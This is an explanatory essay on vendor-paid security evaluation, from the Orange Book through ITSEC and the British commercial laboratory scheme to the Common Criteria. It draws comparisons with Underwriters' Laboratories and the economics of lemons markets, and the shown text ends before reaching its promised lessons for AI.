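# Who Chooses and Pays the Security Tester: Vendor-Paid Evaluation from ITSEC to the Common Criteria, and Its Lessons for AI

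## What a security evaluation is and who depends on it

In a security evaluation, specialists check whether a computer product, such as a firewall, a smartcard or an operating system, protects what its maker claims it protects. At first, the United States government did its own evaluations of products it meant to use. From around 1990, European countries, and later the United States, handed most of this work to commercial laboratories and let the vendor (the company whose product is under test) choose and pay the laboratory. The rules are now set out in an international standard, the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC 15408. Its current edition came out in May 2026.

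The people with the most at stake in an evaluation often have no part in it. If a hospital's firewall fails, the hospital suffers, and so do patients who never knew it had a firewall. Anyone who is harmed if a product fails, whether or not they bought it, is usually called a relying party.

It matters a good deal who bears the loss when security fails. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and one of the sharpest critics of vendor-paid evaluation, gives an example from cash machines in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones and still suffered much less fraud. Anderson argues that they had a reason to spend well because they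 carried the losses. A few countries are thin evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible.

### Why buyers cannot judge security for themselves

A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether a firewall is fast and easy to set up. It is harder to tell whether it keeps intruders out, because a firewall with a hole in it works normally until somebody finds the hole, and whoever finds it may keep quiet. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, extends this point to professional buyers. The largest technology companies may employ enough specialists to assess what they buy, but banks do not. Anderson recalls an interbank committee on security standards where about four people in the room knew the subject, one of them from IBM.

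Economists call this asymmetric information, and the standard illustration is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. In Anderson's version there are 100 good cars on the market, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which and buyers do not. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1000 = 2000$$

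The owner of a good car would lose $1,000 by selling it for $2,000, so owners of good cars don't sell. Buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, and the price drops to $1,000.

The market collapses at other odds too. If buyers expect a share *p* of the cars to be good, they will pay 1000 + 2000*p* dollars, which reaches $3,000 only when *p* is 1. Even with nine good cars in ten, the price is $2,800, still too low to keep the good ones on the market. In real markets the collapse is a little less severe, since some owners have to sell. But an owner who would settle for $1,900 will sell at the $2,000 that buyers pay at even odds, and will leave once half of the good cars have gone and the price has fallen to about $1,667.

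A firewall vendor that spends heavily on security is like someone selling a good used car. Buyers cannot see the extra security, so they will not pay more for it, and the vendor would do better to spend the money on advertising.

An inspector whom buyers trust fixes this market. Once an inspection can prove that a car is good, the car sells for $3,000 again, and its owner will gladly pay for the inspection. So it is not odd in itself for a seller to pay to have its own product tested. But a pass is worth just as much to the owner of a lemon, who could then sell a $1,000 car for $3,000. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, state the condition that economists put on such schemes: the certificate must be cheaper for a good vendor to obtain than for a bad one. In practice, the inspector must fail bad products, or at least make it expensive for them to pass.

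### One firewall, from application to certificate

A hypothetical company, Calder Networks, sells a firewall called the Calder 5. A hospital wants to buy one, but its rules allow only certified products.

Calder begins by specifying the *target of evaluation*, the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory will examine. Suppose this is the Calder 5 running software version 2.3, with remote administration turned off. If the hospital later installs version 2.4 or turns on remote administration, it will be running something that nobody has evaluated.

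Calder then writes a *security target*, which sets out what Calder claims this one product protects and against which threats. It lists threats (an outsider sends traffic that alters the filtering rules), assumptions (administrators are competent and honest), objectives for countering the threats, and detailed requirements the product must meet. The assumptions matter as much as the threats. If Calder assumes that everyone on the hospital's internal network is trustworthy, an attack from an infected computer on a ward falls outside the evaluation, and the firewall can pass without any defence against it.

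Calder can base its security target on a *protection profile*, a reusable set of security requirements for a whole class of products, in this case firewalls. Profiles also exist for operating systems, smartcards and voting machines, and *Assurance and Sustainability* mentions one for the transponders that record when a household bin was last emptied. If Calder and a competitor both follow the same profile, the hospital can compare their firewalls. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a briefing by the evaluation firm atsec, explains that the profile and security target first state the requirements, and evaluators then measure the target of evaluation against them, following a separate methodology that sets the minimum work they must do.

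The *evaluation assurance level*, or EAL, measures how deeply evaluators examined the claims in the security target, not how secure the product is. A hospital may learn less from a deep examination of narrow claims than from a shallower look at broad ones. The scale runs from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires thorough testing and a formally verified design (one whose properties have been proved mathematically). A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the vendor added one or more requirements from a higher level. Commercial products commonly reach EAL4 at most. In 2020, 85 of 1,472 certified products were certified at EAL6 or above.

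Calder now needs a laboratory (called a CLEF in Britain, a CCTL in the US and an ITSEF in the EU). It asks several for a quotation, picks one and signs a contract. The laboratory already has *accreditation* and a *licence*. Accreditation means that an accreditation body has confirmed that the laboratory is competent and follows a quality standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025. The licence comes separately from the national scheme and allows the laboratory to evaluate products under that scheme.

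In the *evaluation*, the laboratory studies Calder's documents, tests the firewall, looks for ways to break it, and explains its verdict in an evaluation technical report. In the *certification*, the *certification body*, typically the defensive arm of the country's signals intelligence agency, reviews the report and decides whether the laboratory did the job properly. If it did, the certification body issues a certificate and adds the Calder 5 to a public catalogue.

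Anderson and Fuloria describe a case in which the difference between evaluation and certification mattered. British banks advertised the terminals into which shoppers type their PINs as "Common Criteria Evaluated". When researchers found that the two most common models were trivial to tamper with, GCHQ, the agency that oversaw British laboratories, disclaimed responsibility because a laboratory had evaluated the terminals but nobody had submitted them for certification. The banks' trade association kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential.

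ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current text of the standard's first part, uses "accreditation" to mean official permission to run a system in its full working environment. In that sense, the hospital's finished network would be accredited. From here on, the word refers only to the accreditation of laboratories.

### Who chooses, who pays, who reads the report, who can punish

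None of the documents Calder has filled in specifies who should hire the laboratory. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) expressly leaves the administrative and legal framework to others, as does the 2026 edition. The national schemes decided that vendors would choose and pay the laboratory, but a hospital could commission an evaluation under the same technical rules.

Four questions bring out what those schemes decide, and for the Calder 5 the answers are these:

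- **Who chooses the tester?** Calder.
- **Who pays?** Calder.
- **Who sees the report?** Calder, the laboratory and the certification body see the full technical report. The hospital gets the certificate and whatever summary is public.
- **Who can punish bad testing?** The scheme can withdraw the licence and the accreditation body can withdraw the accreditation. The hospital has no contract with the laboratory and can do neither.

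The answers could easily differ. Calder might pay a fixed fee to the certification body, which would then assign a laboratory. The money would still come from Calder, but the laboratory would have little to gain by pleasing Calder. Or the government might pay and let Calder choose, in which case public money would go to whichever laboratory Calder expected to be most lenient. Confidentiality also makes failure less damaging, because Calder can try another laboratory if only Calder and the first one know that the firewall did badly.

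Under the Orange Book, the American government's criteria of the 1980s, people had little reason to separate these questions, since the government examined the products, paid for the work and relied on the results. Later writers often treated them as one question, and even Anderson's wording shifts. He calls ITSEC, the European scheme that came next, a "pernicious innovation" in both texts, but his objection in the 2001 paper is that the vendor *paid for* the evaluation, and in the 2020 chapter that the vendor *arranged* it. Both texts go on to describe laboratory shopping, in which a vendor looks for the evaluator who will be easiest, fastest or cheapest. A vendor can do this only if it chooses the laboratory, whoever pays. Payment by the vendor makes the harm worse because the laboratory's income then depends on the vendor's choice.

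### The laboratory that the insurers set up

The most useful comparison is with an older testing house, Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), which fire insurers helped to create because they bore the losses. In 1893 insurers had doubts about covering the World's Fair in Chicago, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect it, and eventually wrote the policies. The following year Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. The laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. Some makers of electrical equipment also backed the venture, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the company's authorised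 history.

Merrill's first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it was fireproof and did not absorb water. Merrill found the first claim true and the second false. This was what security evaluators now call an evaluation against a security target.

*A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), a book to which UL held the copyright, attributes the insurers' motive to "pure self-interest". An insurer sets its premiums by estimating hazards. If it overestimates a switch's safety, it charges too little to cover the fires. It therefore wants accurate information about the switch, including anything the maker would prefer to leave out.

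Even so, the maker was the client. The 1901 charter empowered UL to contract with manufacturers over recommending their appliances to insurers. A maker applied, UL told it how many samples to send, and testing took from ten days to six months, averaging one month in 1916. About half of the products passed, and the maker paid either way. UL sent the full report to the maker, and also sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. Before UL awarded a label, a council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, reviewed the engineers' findings and could withhold approval. Inspectors then visited the factory to check that the goods on sale matched the samples.

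One of Brearley's stories suggests that buyers came to value the UL label. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, an auctioneer assured dealers that a case of electrical receptacles was approved, and it sold for $10 a hundred. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to put the case up again, and the best bid was $4. This is a single anecdote from a book friendly to UL, but the $6 drop looks much like the discount in the used-car market, where buyers pay less because they can't be sure of quality.

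Underwriters Laboratories dates its financial split from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, to 1917. Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, puts the end of insurers' direct support at 22 years after the founding, when fees from manufacturers had made the laboratory self-sustaining. Merrill had complained that press notices exaggerated the Board's annual contributions. UL Solutions (2026), the commercial side of the organization and now listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reported that its annual revenue exceeded $3 billion for the first time in 2025.

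The insurers' laboratory, then, ended up being paid in much the same way as Calder's. But insurers received the favourable results directly, sat on the councils that reviewed them, and could stop giving weight to the label if labelled goods kept catching fire. The label also carried the tester's own name, so a maker that hired a more lenient laboratory would not get a UL label, whereas Calder gets the same national certificate from whichever licensed laboratory it picks.

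*Assurance and Sustainability* rates the incentives of insurers' laboratories as only "somewhat aligned", because much of their income comes from testing fees. Locks show how weak that alignment can be. By the 2000s burglars could open many high-security locks by "bumping", or striking a specially cut key so that the pins jump clear. The American standards, including UL's, required a lock to resist picking for a set time but did not mention bumping. Anderson and Fuloria conclude that the vendors had in effect written the standards and had chosen threats their locks could already withstand. UL later set up a task force to rewrite the standards. German insurers' laboratories had been willing to withdraw certifications as attacks improved, but American ones seemed reluctant, and Anderson guesses that they were afraid of being sued.

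## The government tests the products it buys, 1970 to the late 1990s

By the late 1960s American military agencies were starting to share large computers among many users at once. Until then they had protected secret data by locking the whole machine in a vault. On a shared machine, a person with no security clearance could use a terminal while the computer held secret files. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command needed such a machine because most of its flights were unclassified but a few were secret, and the same aircraft and crews flew both.

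In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency organised a task force under Willis Ware to recommend safeguards. The RAND Corporation published the task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, in February 1970. It is usually called the Ware Report. The task force concluded that nobody could yet build a shared system that would reliably keep secrets from users without security clearances, and that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to help.

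It also recommended that any computer handling classified information undergo "inspection and test by expert technical personnel acting for the Responsible Authority". *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) contrasts this passage with later practice. The Responsible Authority was the head of the department or agency that ran the computer. That person decided how long and thorough the inspection would be, and would also have to answer for a leak.

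The task force wanted three kinds of inspection: one of the design, one of each installed system with its staff and procedures, and periodic re-inspection. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Orange Book and the Common Criteria cover only the design. A good rating therefore did not mean that a particular installed system was secure.

### From building secure computers to grading commercial ones

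For most of the 1970s the military paid contractors to build secure operating systems. Late in the decade a Pentagon official, Steve Walker, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, vendors would build products for the open market, and the government would grade them. The fullest history of the change is *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) by Steven Lipner, who worked on the early Air Force projects, reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later led secure software development at Microsoft. He recalls that vendors disliked the new plan less than they disliked building to government specifications. The Defense Department also hoped to save money. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, officials blamed the high price of secure computers on a small market and expected a common standard to enlarge it.

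The evaluation centre opened in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and later became the National Computer Security Center. In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover.

The Orange Book sorted products into classes, each of which included all the requirements of the class below. A product that qualified for none of them was rated D. The last column shows the number of products in each class in late October 1990. The NSA supplied these figures to a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The committee printed them in "Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well", a chapter of its 1991 report.

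| Class | What it added | Products rated by October 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can keep other users out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, finer control over access | 13 |
| B1 | Security labels on data, and mandatory access control | 3 |
| B2 | A formal policy model, a search for hidden leaks, stronger logins | 2 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 0 |
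| A1 | Mathematical proofs about the design | 1 |

The main difference was between C and B. In a C system, the owner of a file decided who could read it, while a B system labeled files and users by level of secrecy and enforced the rules even if the owner wanted to share. This was called mandatory access control, and the military cared about it most. Systems in higher classes could hold data from a wider range of secrecy levels. A B3 system, for example, could hold Unclassified, Confidential and Secret data together.

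At C2, evaluators checked that each user logged in individually, that the system recorded events relevant to security, and that a new file never contained remnants of a deleted one. They read the manuals and the design and test documents, ran the vendor's tests and added their own. IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframes, seems to have missed C2 because of the check on deleted files. A draft of the Orange Book had given it as an example of a likely C2 product, but IBM's engineers thought that clearing old data would slow the machine too much, and RACF received a C1 in 1984. A competing product that had the control RACF lacked received a C2 at about the same time.

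For a B2 rating, evaluators studied a formal model of the security policy and checked that the vendor had separated the code that enforced it from everything else. They looked for covert channels, which leak information through something not meant to carry it, such as how busy the processor is. They checked for a trusted path, which assures a user that a login prompt comes from the real system rather than an impostor program. They also tried hard to break into the system.

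A1 required no security features beyond those of B3, but the vendor had to write the design in a formal mathematical language and prove that it matched the security policy. Evaluators had to be satisfied with the proofs, and they also checked that the vendor could deliver the product to customers without anyone tampering with it. The proofs covered the design but not the program code. Early drafts had included an A2 class for verified code, but the final version mentioned it only as a future possibility.

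### A product's route through the NSA

If Calder Networks, the fictional firewall company, had wanted an Orange Book rating in the 1990s, it would have applied to the NSA's Trusted Product Evaluation Program. It could not have asked several laboratories for quotes. The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, in an edition from about 1998, describes the program's steps.

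Calder would first send a proposal describing the product and its market, including which government agencies would buy it and in what numbers. The NSA checked these claims, along with the company's finances, and could turn the product down for lack of demand. Only American companies could apply. Anderson and Fuloria write that a vendor needed a government sponsor to be accepted. The later procedures let vendors apply directly, but the NSA weighed military demand so heavily that the difference may have been small. The Computer Security Act of 1987 also confined the NSA to products meant to protect classified information, so demand from hospitals would not have qualified the Calder 5 for evaluation.

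A small team then made a technical assessment, a quick check of whether the product and its paperwork were ready. Often they were not, and Calder would spend months getting advice. The advice came from NSA staff or, for a C2 or B1 product, usually from consultants Calder hired. Next, about five evaluators would visit for seven to ten days to decide whether the evaluation could begin. A vendor that was still unprepared at a second such review had to start again with a new proposal.

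If Calder passed, the NSA assigned an evaluation team when one was free, ranking the waiting products by military need and market share. Calder's engineers trained the team for two or three weeks. The team analysed the design, defended its analysis before a review board, tested the product at Calder's site and presented the results to the board. NSA managers made the final decision and added the product to the Evaluated Products List.

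The NSA chose the testers, and taxpayers paid them. The NSA published a final report on each rated product and reserved the right to publish one on a product that dropped out of evaluation, which made it harder for a vendor to hide a bad result. But no outside body could discipline the NSA for poor testing. If the NSA cancelled an evaluation, the vendor could appeal only to more senior NSA managers.

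The evaluation was free to the vendor, but the vendor had other expenses. The National Computer Security Center's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, from about 1996, lists travel, training for the evaluators, engineers' time, and the cost of bringing the product up to standard. According to Chokhani (1992), manufacturers paid to design and develop the product, and the government paid to evaluate it.

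The NSA could not evaluate every new release of a rated product, so it let a specially trained vendor employee analyse the changes and present them to the review board.

### How long it took and how many got through

*Assurance and Sustainability* reports that an evaluation could take two or three years, while the National Computer Security Center expected about one year for a C2 or B1 product. The Center's figure is lower partly because it excluded the months of preparation before the preliminary review ended, and partly because it described the programme after reforms. The Center acknowledged that earlier evaluations had taken longer, in part because vendors were still fixing their documents and tests during the evaluation.

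Few products completed evaluation. The NSA counted 20 in October 1990, which matches the sum of Lipner's yearly totals for 1984 to 1990. He lists another 15 for 1991 to 1993, 28 for 1994 and 1995, and 13 for 1996 to 1998. The total for the fifteen years is 76, including repeat evaluations of the same product.

Lipner credits much of the increase to a policy nicknamed "C2 by '92". In 1987 a government committee had ordered federal agencies and their contractors to have C2-level protection by 1992 on shared computers holding classified or sensitive information. The busiest year was 1994, two years after the deadline, which would make sense if evaluations were slow.

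There is less information on staffing, as the NSA's budget was secret and the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) gives no headcount. The report describes the evaluators as largely recent graduates with little practical experience of building complex systems, and attributes this to government salary limits. In 1990 the NSA reduced the centre to a small office that dealt with vendors, and moved the evaluations to other NSA staff, with some help from outside research organisations.

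### Strict testers with no reason to hurry

Ross Anderson calls the Orange Book a "collective relying-party scheme", like the insurers' laboratory. The comparison holds up well in one respect, because the NSA had nothing to gain by passing a weak product. Its evaluators were strict. By the mid-1980s they were demanding detailed design documents even at C2, where the Orange Book required little design documentation, arguing that they could not otherwise understand what they were evaluating. Vendors hired people to write documents that their engineers did not use. In 1988 an evaluator wrote on the programme's discussion forum that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Vendors complained that official interpretations of the rules were opaque and one-sided.

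It is less clear that this strictness made products more secure. Lipner thinks that much of the documentation was wasted effort and that the Orange Book did more harm than good, although he grants that it made vendors take security more seriously. He saw much of this from the vendors' side, but he had also helped shape the criteria.

The NSA also had less reason than an insurer to work quickly. A fire insurer that takes three years to approve a safer switch pays for fires in the meantime. The NSA tested mostly on behalf of other agencies, and delays hurt those agencies and the vendors. The NSA looked bad if an evaluator missed a flaw, but it lost very little if he took an extra year. "We don't speed things up," one member of the centre's staff told the National Academies committee.

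The database company Sybase faced this kind of delay. It released a secure database in February 1990 after five years of work, and the Air Force adopted it for the system that monitored its worldwide airlift. The NSA could not yet rate the product because the agency had not finished its criteria for databases. It issued them in April 1991, and the committee had expected an official opinion at least six months after that. On that estimate, Sybase would have been selling the database for about twenty months before the government gave its opinion.

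Other ratings arrived after the vendor had replaced the product. The NSA itself ended up using an outdated rated product. It ran its discussion forum on Multics, an operating system that had earned a B2 rating in 1985. By 1990 the manufacturer was preparing to discontinue Multics, and by about 1996 the NSA was saying it could not host the programme's website on Multics because the system lacked the necessary network features.

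### Why officials thought the market was weak

Vendors told the National Academies committee that they did not build more secure products because security was hard to sell. Customers did not understand the risks, and managers did not want to pay. The first vendor to bring out a secure product could charge extra for only a year or two before buyers expected the same protection as standard. Export rules also discouraged them, because the government reviewed each foreign sale of a product at B3 or above, and vendors often made half their revenue abroad.

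The government was an unreliable customer too. The committee looked at 30 federal requests for bids from 1989, and five had no security requirements. The Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because nobody sold one that met it. Agencies that were supposed to buy rated products tended to buy whatever was available and did the job. Vendors could see that they lost few sales by not having a rating, so they had little reason to seek one, and agencies kept finding few rated products. The committee admitted that market data were poor and that it had relied heavily on its members' experience.

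Lipner puts more of the blame on the criteria. He writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not want mandatory access control and would not use it. In a Navy experiment, a message system built on these rules had proved almost unusable. Digital Equipment, the last major vendor attempting a high-security evaluation, cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. If Lipner is right, faster evaluators would have helped C2 products but done little for the classes the military cared about most.

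The National Research Council's committee wanted faster evaluations, and it wanted vendors to pay for them. It called continued government funding "unrealistic". When the government pays, it argued, the number of evaluators depends on the budget rather than on how many products are waiting. With fees from vendors, the evaluating body could hire enough people to finish each evaluation as the product reached the market.

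But the committee wanted a single non-profit body, the Information Security Foundation, to evaluate products, rather than letting vendors pick their evaluator. Vendors would not control the foundation, and users would help govern it. Its budget would be $15 million to $20 million a year. If 200 large companies that used computers paid $50,000 each, they would supply $10 million, and 20 vendors paying an average of $250,000 would add $5 million. Vendors would also pay for each evaluation at cost, but these subscriptions would support a core staff, so the foundation would not depend on any one vendor's fee. The committee also wanted only one recognised source of evaluations for each type of system, so a vendor could not have taken its product to another evaluator. It was already uneasy about the NSA's use of outside evaluators, and asked what incentives they would have.

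The governments that moved to commercial laboratories in the following years charged vendors, as the committee had advised, but also let them choose the laboratory.

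## Vendors begin to choose and pay the laboratory, 1989 to 2000

In December 1989 the British government announced a scheme in which commercial laboratories would evaluate the security of computer products and a government office would certify the results. The scheme took effect in July 1990 and was fully running by early 1991, according to the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *Description of the Scheme* (2000). The certifying office belonged to the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the arm of GCHQ that advised government departments on protecting their information.

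At the time, Britain had one set of security criteria for government use and had proposed another for commercial products. Germany published its own criteria in 1989, and France was working on a set too. A vendor selling in all three countries might have needed three different evaluations. These countries and the Netherlands merged their work into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, and issued version 1.2 in June 1991 for a provisional period of two years. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), the edition printed in London, gives three reasons for the merger: the countries could pool their experience, industry did not want a different standard in each country, and the basic ideas were already the same. Their eventual aim was to accept one another's results.

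### What the vendor claimed and how deeply the laboratory checked it

Each Orange Book class combined a fixed set of security functions with a fixed depth of checking. This suited military operating systems but was awkward for newer kinds of product that needed different functions.

ITSEC separated a product's security functions from its evaluation level. The vendor listed the functions in the security target and chose a level from E1 to E6. A product that failed got E0.

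The level expressed confidence in the product's *correctness*, meaning that it did what its specification said. Evaluators also had to assess *effectiveness*, or whether the product's functions would stop the threats. A lock can match its drawings and still be easy to pick. Evaluators asked whether the functions suited the threats and worked together, whether an administrator could unknowingly leave the product insecure, and whether it had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They also rated its resistance to direct attack as basic, medium or high. A product that still had an exploitable weakness at the end of the evaluation failed, whatever level the vendor had chosen.

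Higher levels required more evidence and fuller argument. In ITSEC's terms, a vendor might have to *state* a fact about its design, *describe* it in detail, or *explain* it, which meant justifying it as well.

Vendors could write their own list of functions or adopt one of ten ready-made classes from the German criteria. Five of these closely followed the Orange Book, and the others covered needs such as keeping a system available. The table shows the intended matches between the Orange Book and ITSEC. The last column gives the rough Common Criteria equivalent of each E level, from the UK scheme's booklet *UK IT security evaluation & certification scheme* (about 2000).

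| Orange Book class | ITSEC functions and level | Common Criteria level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | F-C1, E1 | EAL2 |
| C2 | F-C2, E2 | EAL3 |
| B1 | F-B1, E3 | EAL4 |
| B2 | F-B2, E4 | EAL5 |
| B3 | F-B3, E5 | EAL6 |
| A1 | F-B3, E6 | EAL7 |

Suppose Calder Networks claimed only that its firewall filtered traffic by address and logged whatever it blocked, while a competitor claimed those functions and secure remote administration. Both firewalls could earn E3, and a hospital would have to read both security targets to see the difference. According to the British booklet, ITSEC adapted readily to new types of product, but buyers found it harder to compare what two certified products did. The certification body reviewed each security target before the evaluation started, but within that limit the vendor chose both the laboratory and what it would examine.

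### Who could commission an evaluation

ITSEC did not require the vendor to pay. It called whoever requested the evaluation the "sponsor", who could be a user or a vendor. The expected sponsors were the future users for a custom-built system, and the manufacturer or seller for an off-the-shelf product.

Vendors had a practical advantage as sponsors, because a sponsor had to supply the technical information that evaluators needed, and usually only the vendor had the design documents. At most evaluation levels, a hospital that wanted the Calder 5 evaluated would have needed Calder's cooperation.

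ITSEC also made national certification bodies responsible for "the selection and control of approved evaluators" and left the procedures to them. In Britain, the certification body decided which laboratories could enter the market, and each vendor then picked one.

### The contract between vendor and laboratory

If Calder had wanted an E3 certificate in Britain in the mid-1990s, it would first have looked for a laboratory. The ITSEC Scheme's *Security Evaluation for IT Products*, a guide for vendors issued in March 1996, lists contacts at five: Admiral Management Services, EDS Defence, Logica, Secure Information Systems and Data Sciences. These laboratories belonged to established computer services companies.

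Calder could send a draft security target to several laboratories and invite bids. Each laboratory would use the draft to estimate the work and the product's chances of passing. The certification body wanted vendors to compare prices, and its later booklet advised vendors to get quotes and study them carefully before choosing.

Calder and its chosen laboratory then agreed a price and a timetable and signed a contract. The certification body assigned an official, the certifier, to each evaluation. The rules allowed the certifier to attend meetings between the two companies but did not require it when they discussed money (UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme, *The Appointment of Commercial Evaluation Facilities*, 1997).

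Next, the laboratory wrote a work programme for the certification body to approve. If the planned work seemed insufficient for the level Calder wanted, the certification body could tell the laboratory to do more. This limited how far a laboratory could undercut its rivals by doing less.

Calder handed over the firewall, its manuals, design documents and test results, and gave the evaluators access to its engineers and development site. Above level E1, the evaluators mainly checked the vendor's own tests, and ran others to audit those results and look for weaknesses. When they found a problem, they told Calder and the certification body at the same time. Calder could fix it, carry on and accept the effect on the certificate, or abandon the evaluation. It could not get a certificate until the certification body was satisfied that it had dealt with every exploitable flaw.

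At the end of the evaluation, the laboratory sent its technical report to the certification body, which aimed to finish a public report within eight weeks. Calder and the laboratory both checked the draft of the public report. Calder needed the certification body's permission to show the technical report to anyone else.

A vendor could also keep a failure private. The public catalogue listed a product still under evaluation only if the vendor asked, according to the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *Developers' Guide Part I* (1996). Calder could therefore drop an evaluation that was going badly, and its customers might never learn it had started.

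At first the certification body charged vendors nothing. From April 1997 it had to cover its costs, so vendors paid it as well as the laboratory.

### What the impartiality rules covered

The British scheme required that neither the laboratory nor its evaluators have "a commercial or financial interest in the outcome of the evaluation". Several more specific rules supported this:

- Nobody could evaluate a product they had helped to develop, or on which they had given advice that compromised their independence.
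- Evaluators could not work under the same immediate manager as the product's developers.
- A laboratory could not normally evaluate its parent company's products. The certification body had made exceptions, mostly for government systems.
- The laboratory had to occupy a separate building, or an isolated wing or floor, with its own telephone number, so that the parent company could not work out who its clients were.
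- A laboratory could not make any deal that depended on the award of a certificate.

Because such deals were banned, Calder could not offer a bonus for a pass, and the laboratory had no reason to fear losing its fee if the product failed. But Calder could still take its next product, or the next version of the same firewall, to another laboratory. The rules did not address the laboratory's interest in winning those future contracts.

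That interest may also have been strengthened by the rule that a laboratory's primary business had to be evaluation under the scheme. The certification body reasonably wanted stable teams of specialists, but such a laboratory had little other income if vendors went elsewhere. Government departments were also customers, for their own systems, and had good reason to want strict testing.

Laboratories also sold advice, and vendors commonly hired the same laboratory to help them prepare for an evaluation and to carry it out. The laboratory had to define the scope of the advice and satisfy the certification body that it would not affect the evaluators' independence. The 1996 vendors' guide nevertheless describes the process as a partnership in which "every effort is made to achieve certification to the required level". This promise can be read innocently, since a laboratory that gets a vendor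 to fix a flaw has made the product safer, but it is an odd one to make on behalf of an impartial examiner.

The scheme addressed the worry that vendors would look for a lenient laboratory with a principle of *reproducibility*, under which different laboratories given the same product and security target should reach the same verdict. If they did, a vendor could get a lower price or an earlier finish by choosing carefully, but not an easier pass.

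According to the scheme's own documents, it did not hold completely. Some tests required subjective judgement, so the accreditation body could not cover them. Most of these came under effectiveness, the part of ITSEC in which evaluators looked for exploitable weaknesses. A lenient laboratory could do the most harm here by not looking thoroughly. The certification body was the main safeguard against a laboratory that wanted to please its client. To keep the laboratories consistent, it issued interpretations, followed each evaluation and reviewed the results.

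### How a laboratory got its licence and could lose it

The 1993 European evaluation manual, ITSEM, required a laboratory to be "licensed by the Certification Body to perform ITSEC security evaluations". By 1997 Britain had replaced "licence" with "appointment", for legal reasons related to charging fees. The scheme kept the acronym CLEF but changed the full name from "Commercial Licensed Evaluation Facility" to "CommerciaL Evaluation Facility", taking the L from the end of the first word.

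A company that wanted a licence sent the certification body a proposal. If the proposal was good enough, the company got a provisional licence and its staff began training. It then had to find a product or system for a trial evaluation, preferably at E3. Three or four trainees would work on the evaluation for three to four months, and at first an official from the certification body would supervise them closely.

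Towards the end of the trial, assessors from the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) visited. They expected to need only a day or two each for the categories of work at the laboratory and work at other sites. They examined the laboratory's procedures and made no judgement about the product. A certifier then studied the trial report in detail, and the company could get a full licence only if the certifier recommended it.

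UKAS normally returned to the laboratory after six months and then every year. It did a fuller reassessment after three and a half years and then every four years. The certification body also monitored the laboratory's work from one evaluation to the next.

The certification body could withdraw a licence at short notice if the laboratory's accreditation lapsed or if it committed a "serious breach of the conditions of appointment". Otherwise it normally gave six months' notice. By 2000 the rules also mentioned suspension. A takeover of the laboratory's parent company triggered a review. Laboratories could appeal to the scheme's management board.

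The officials who could withdraw a laboratory's licence also had reasons to keep laboratories in business. The management board's stated aims included "the commercial viability of existing CLEFs" and enough laboratories to meet demand. It also wanted to discourage monopolies. The deputy head of the certification body had the job of passing business contacts to the laboratories. The country had only five laboratories, so losing one would have reduced competition and possibly lengthened waits. Withdrawing a licence would therefore have set back some of the officials' other goals, though none of this shows that they overlooked bad work.

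Germany licensed commercial laboratories soon afterwards. The *List of CC/ITSEC testing laboratories* from BSI, the German federal agency for information security, includes three licensed between November 1992 and January 1993.

### The case for commercial laboratories

Officials and scheme documents gave four main reasons for the new arrangement: trade, capacity, speed and cost.

Trade was the most prominent reason. The vendors' guide explains that governments wanted to avoid "artificial trade barriers", and a certificate that other countries accepted would spare vendors repeat evaluations. Mutual recognition took most of the decade to arrange. A European agreement to recognise ITSEC certificates came into force in March 1998, and by 2000 it covered eleven countries, which accepted certificates from the British, French and German certification bodies. The Netherlands had helped to write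 ITSEC and signed the agreement, but its certification body was not among them.

The British government left the supply of laboratories mainly to "the operation of market forces", so capacity did not depend on a public budget. By about 2000 Britain had certified more than 230 products and systems, and another 70 were under evaluation. The NSA had completed 76 evaluations in fifteen years. The difference is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because the British one includes custom-built systems.

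The evidence on speed is weaker. The 1996 guide for developers estimated up to six months for E1, six to eighteen months for E2, and eight to twenty-four months for E3. After its reforms, the NSA expected to spend about a year on a C2 or B1 product, roughly equivalent to E2 or E3. So a British evaluation was not obviously faster once it had begun. The vendor probably saved more time at the start, because it did not have to show military demand or wait for a government team.

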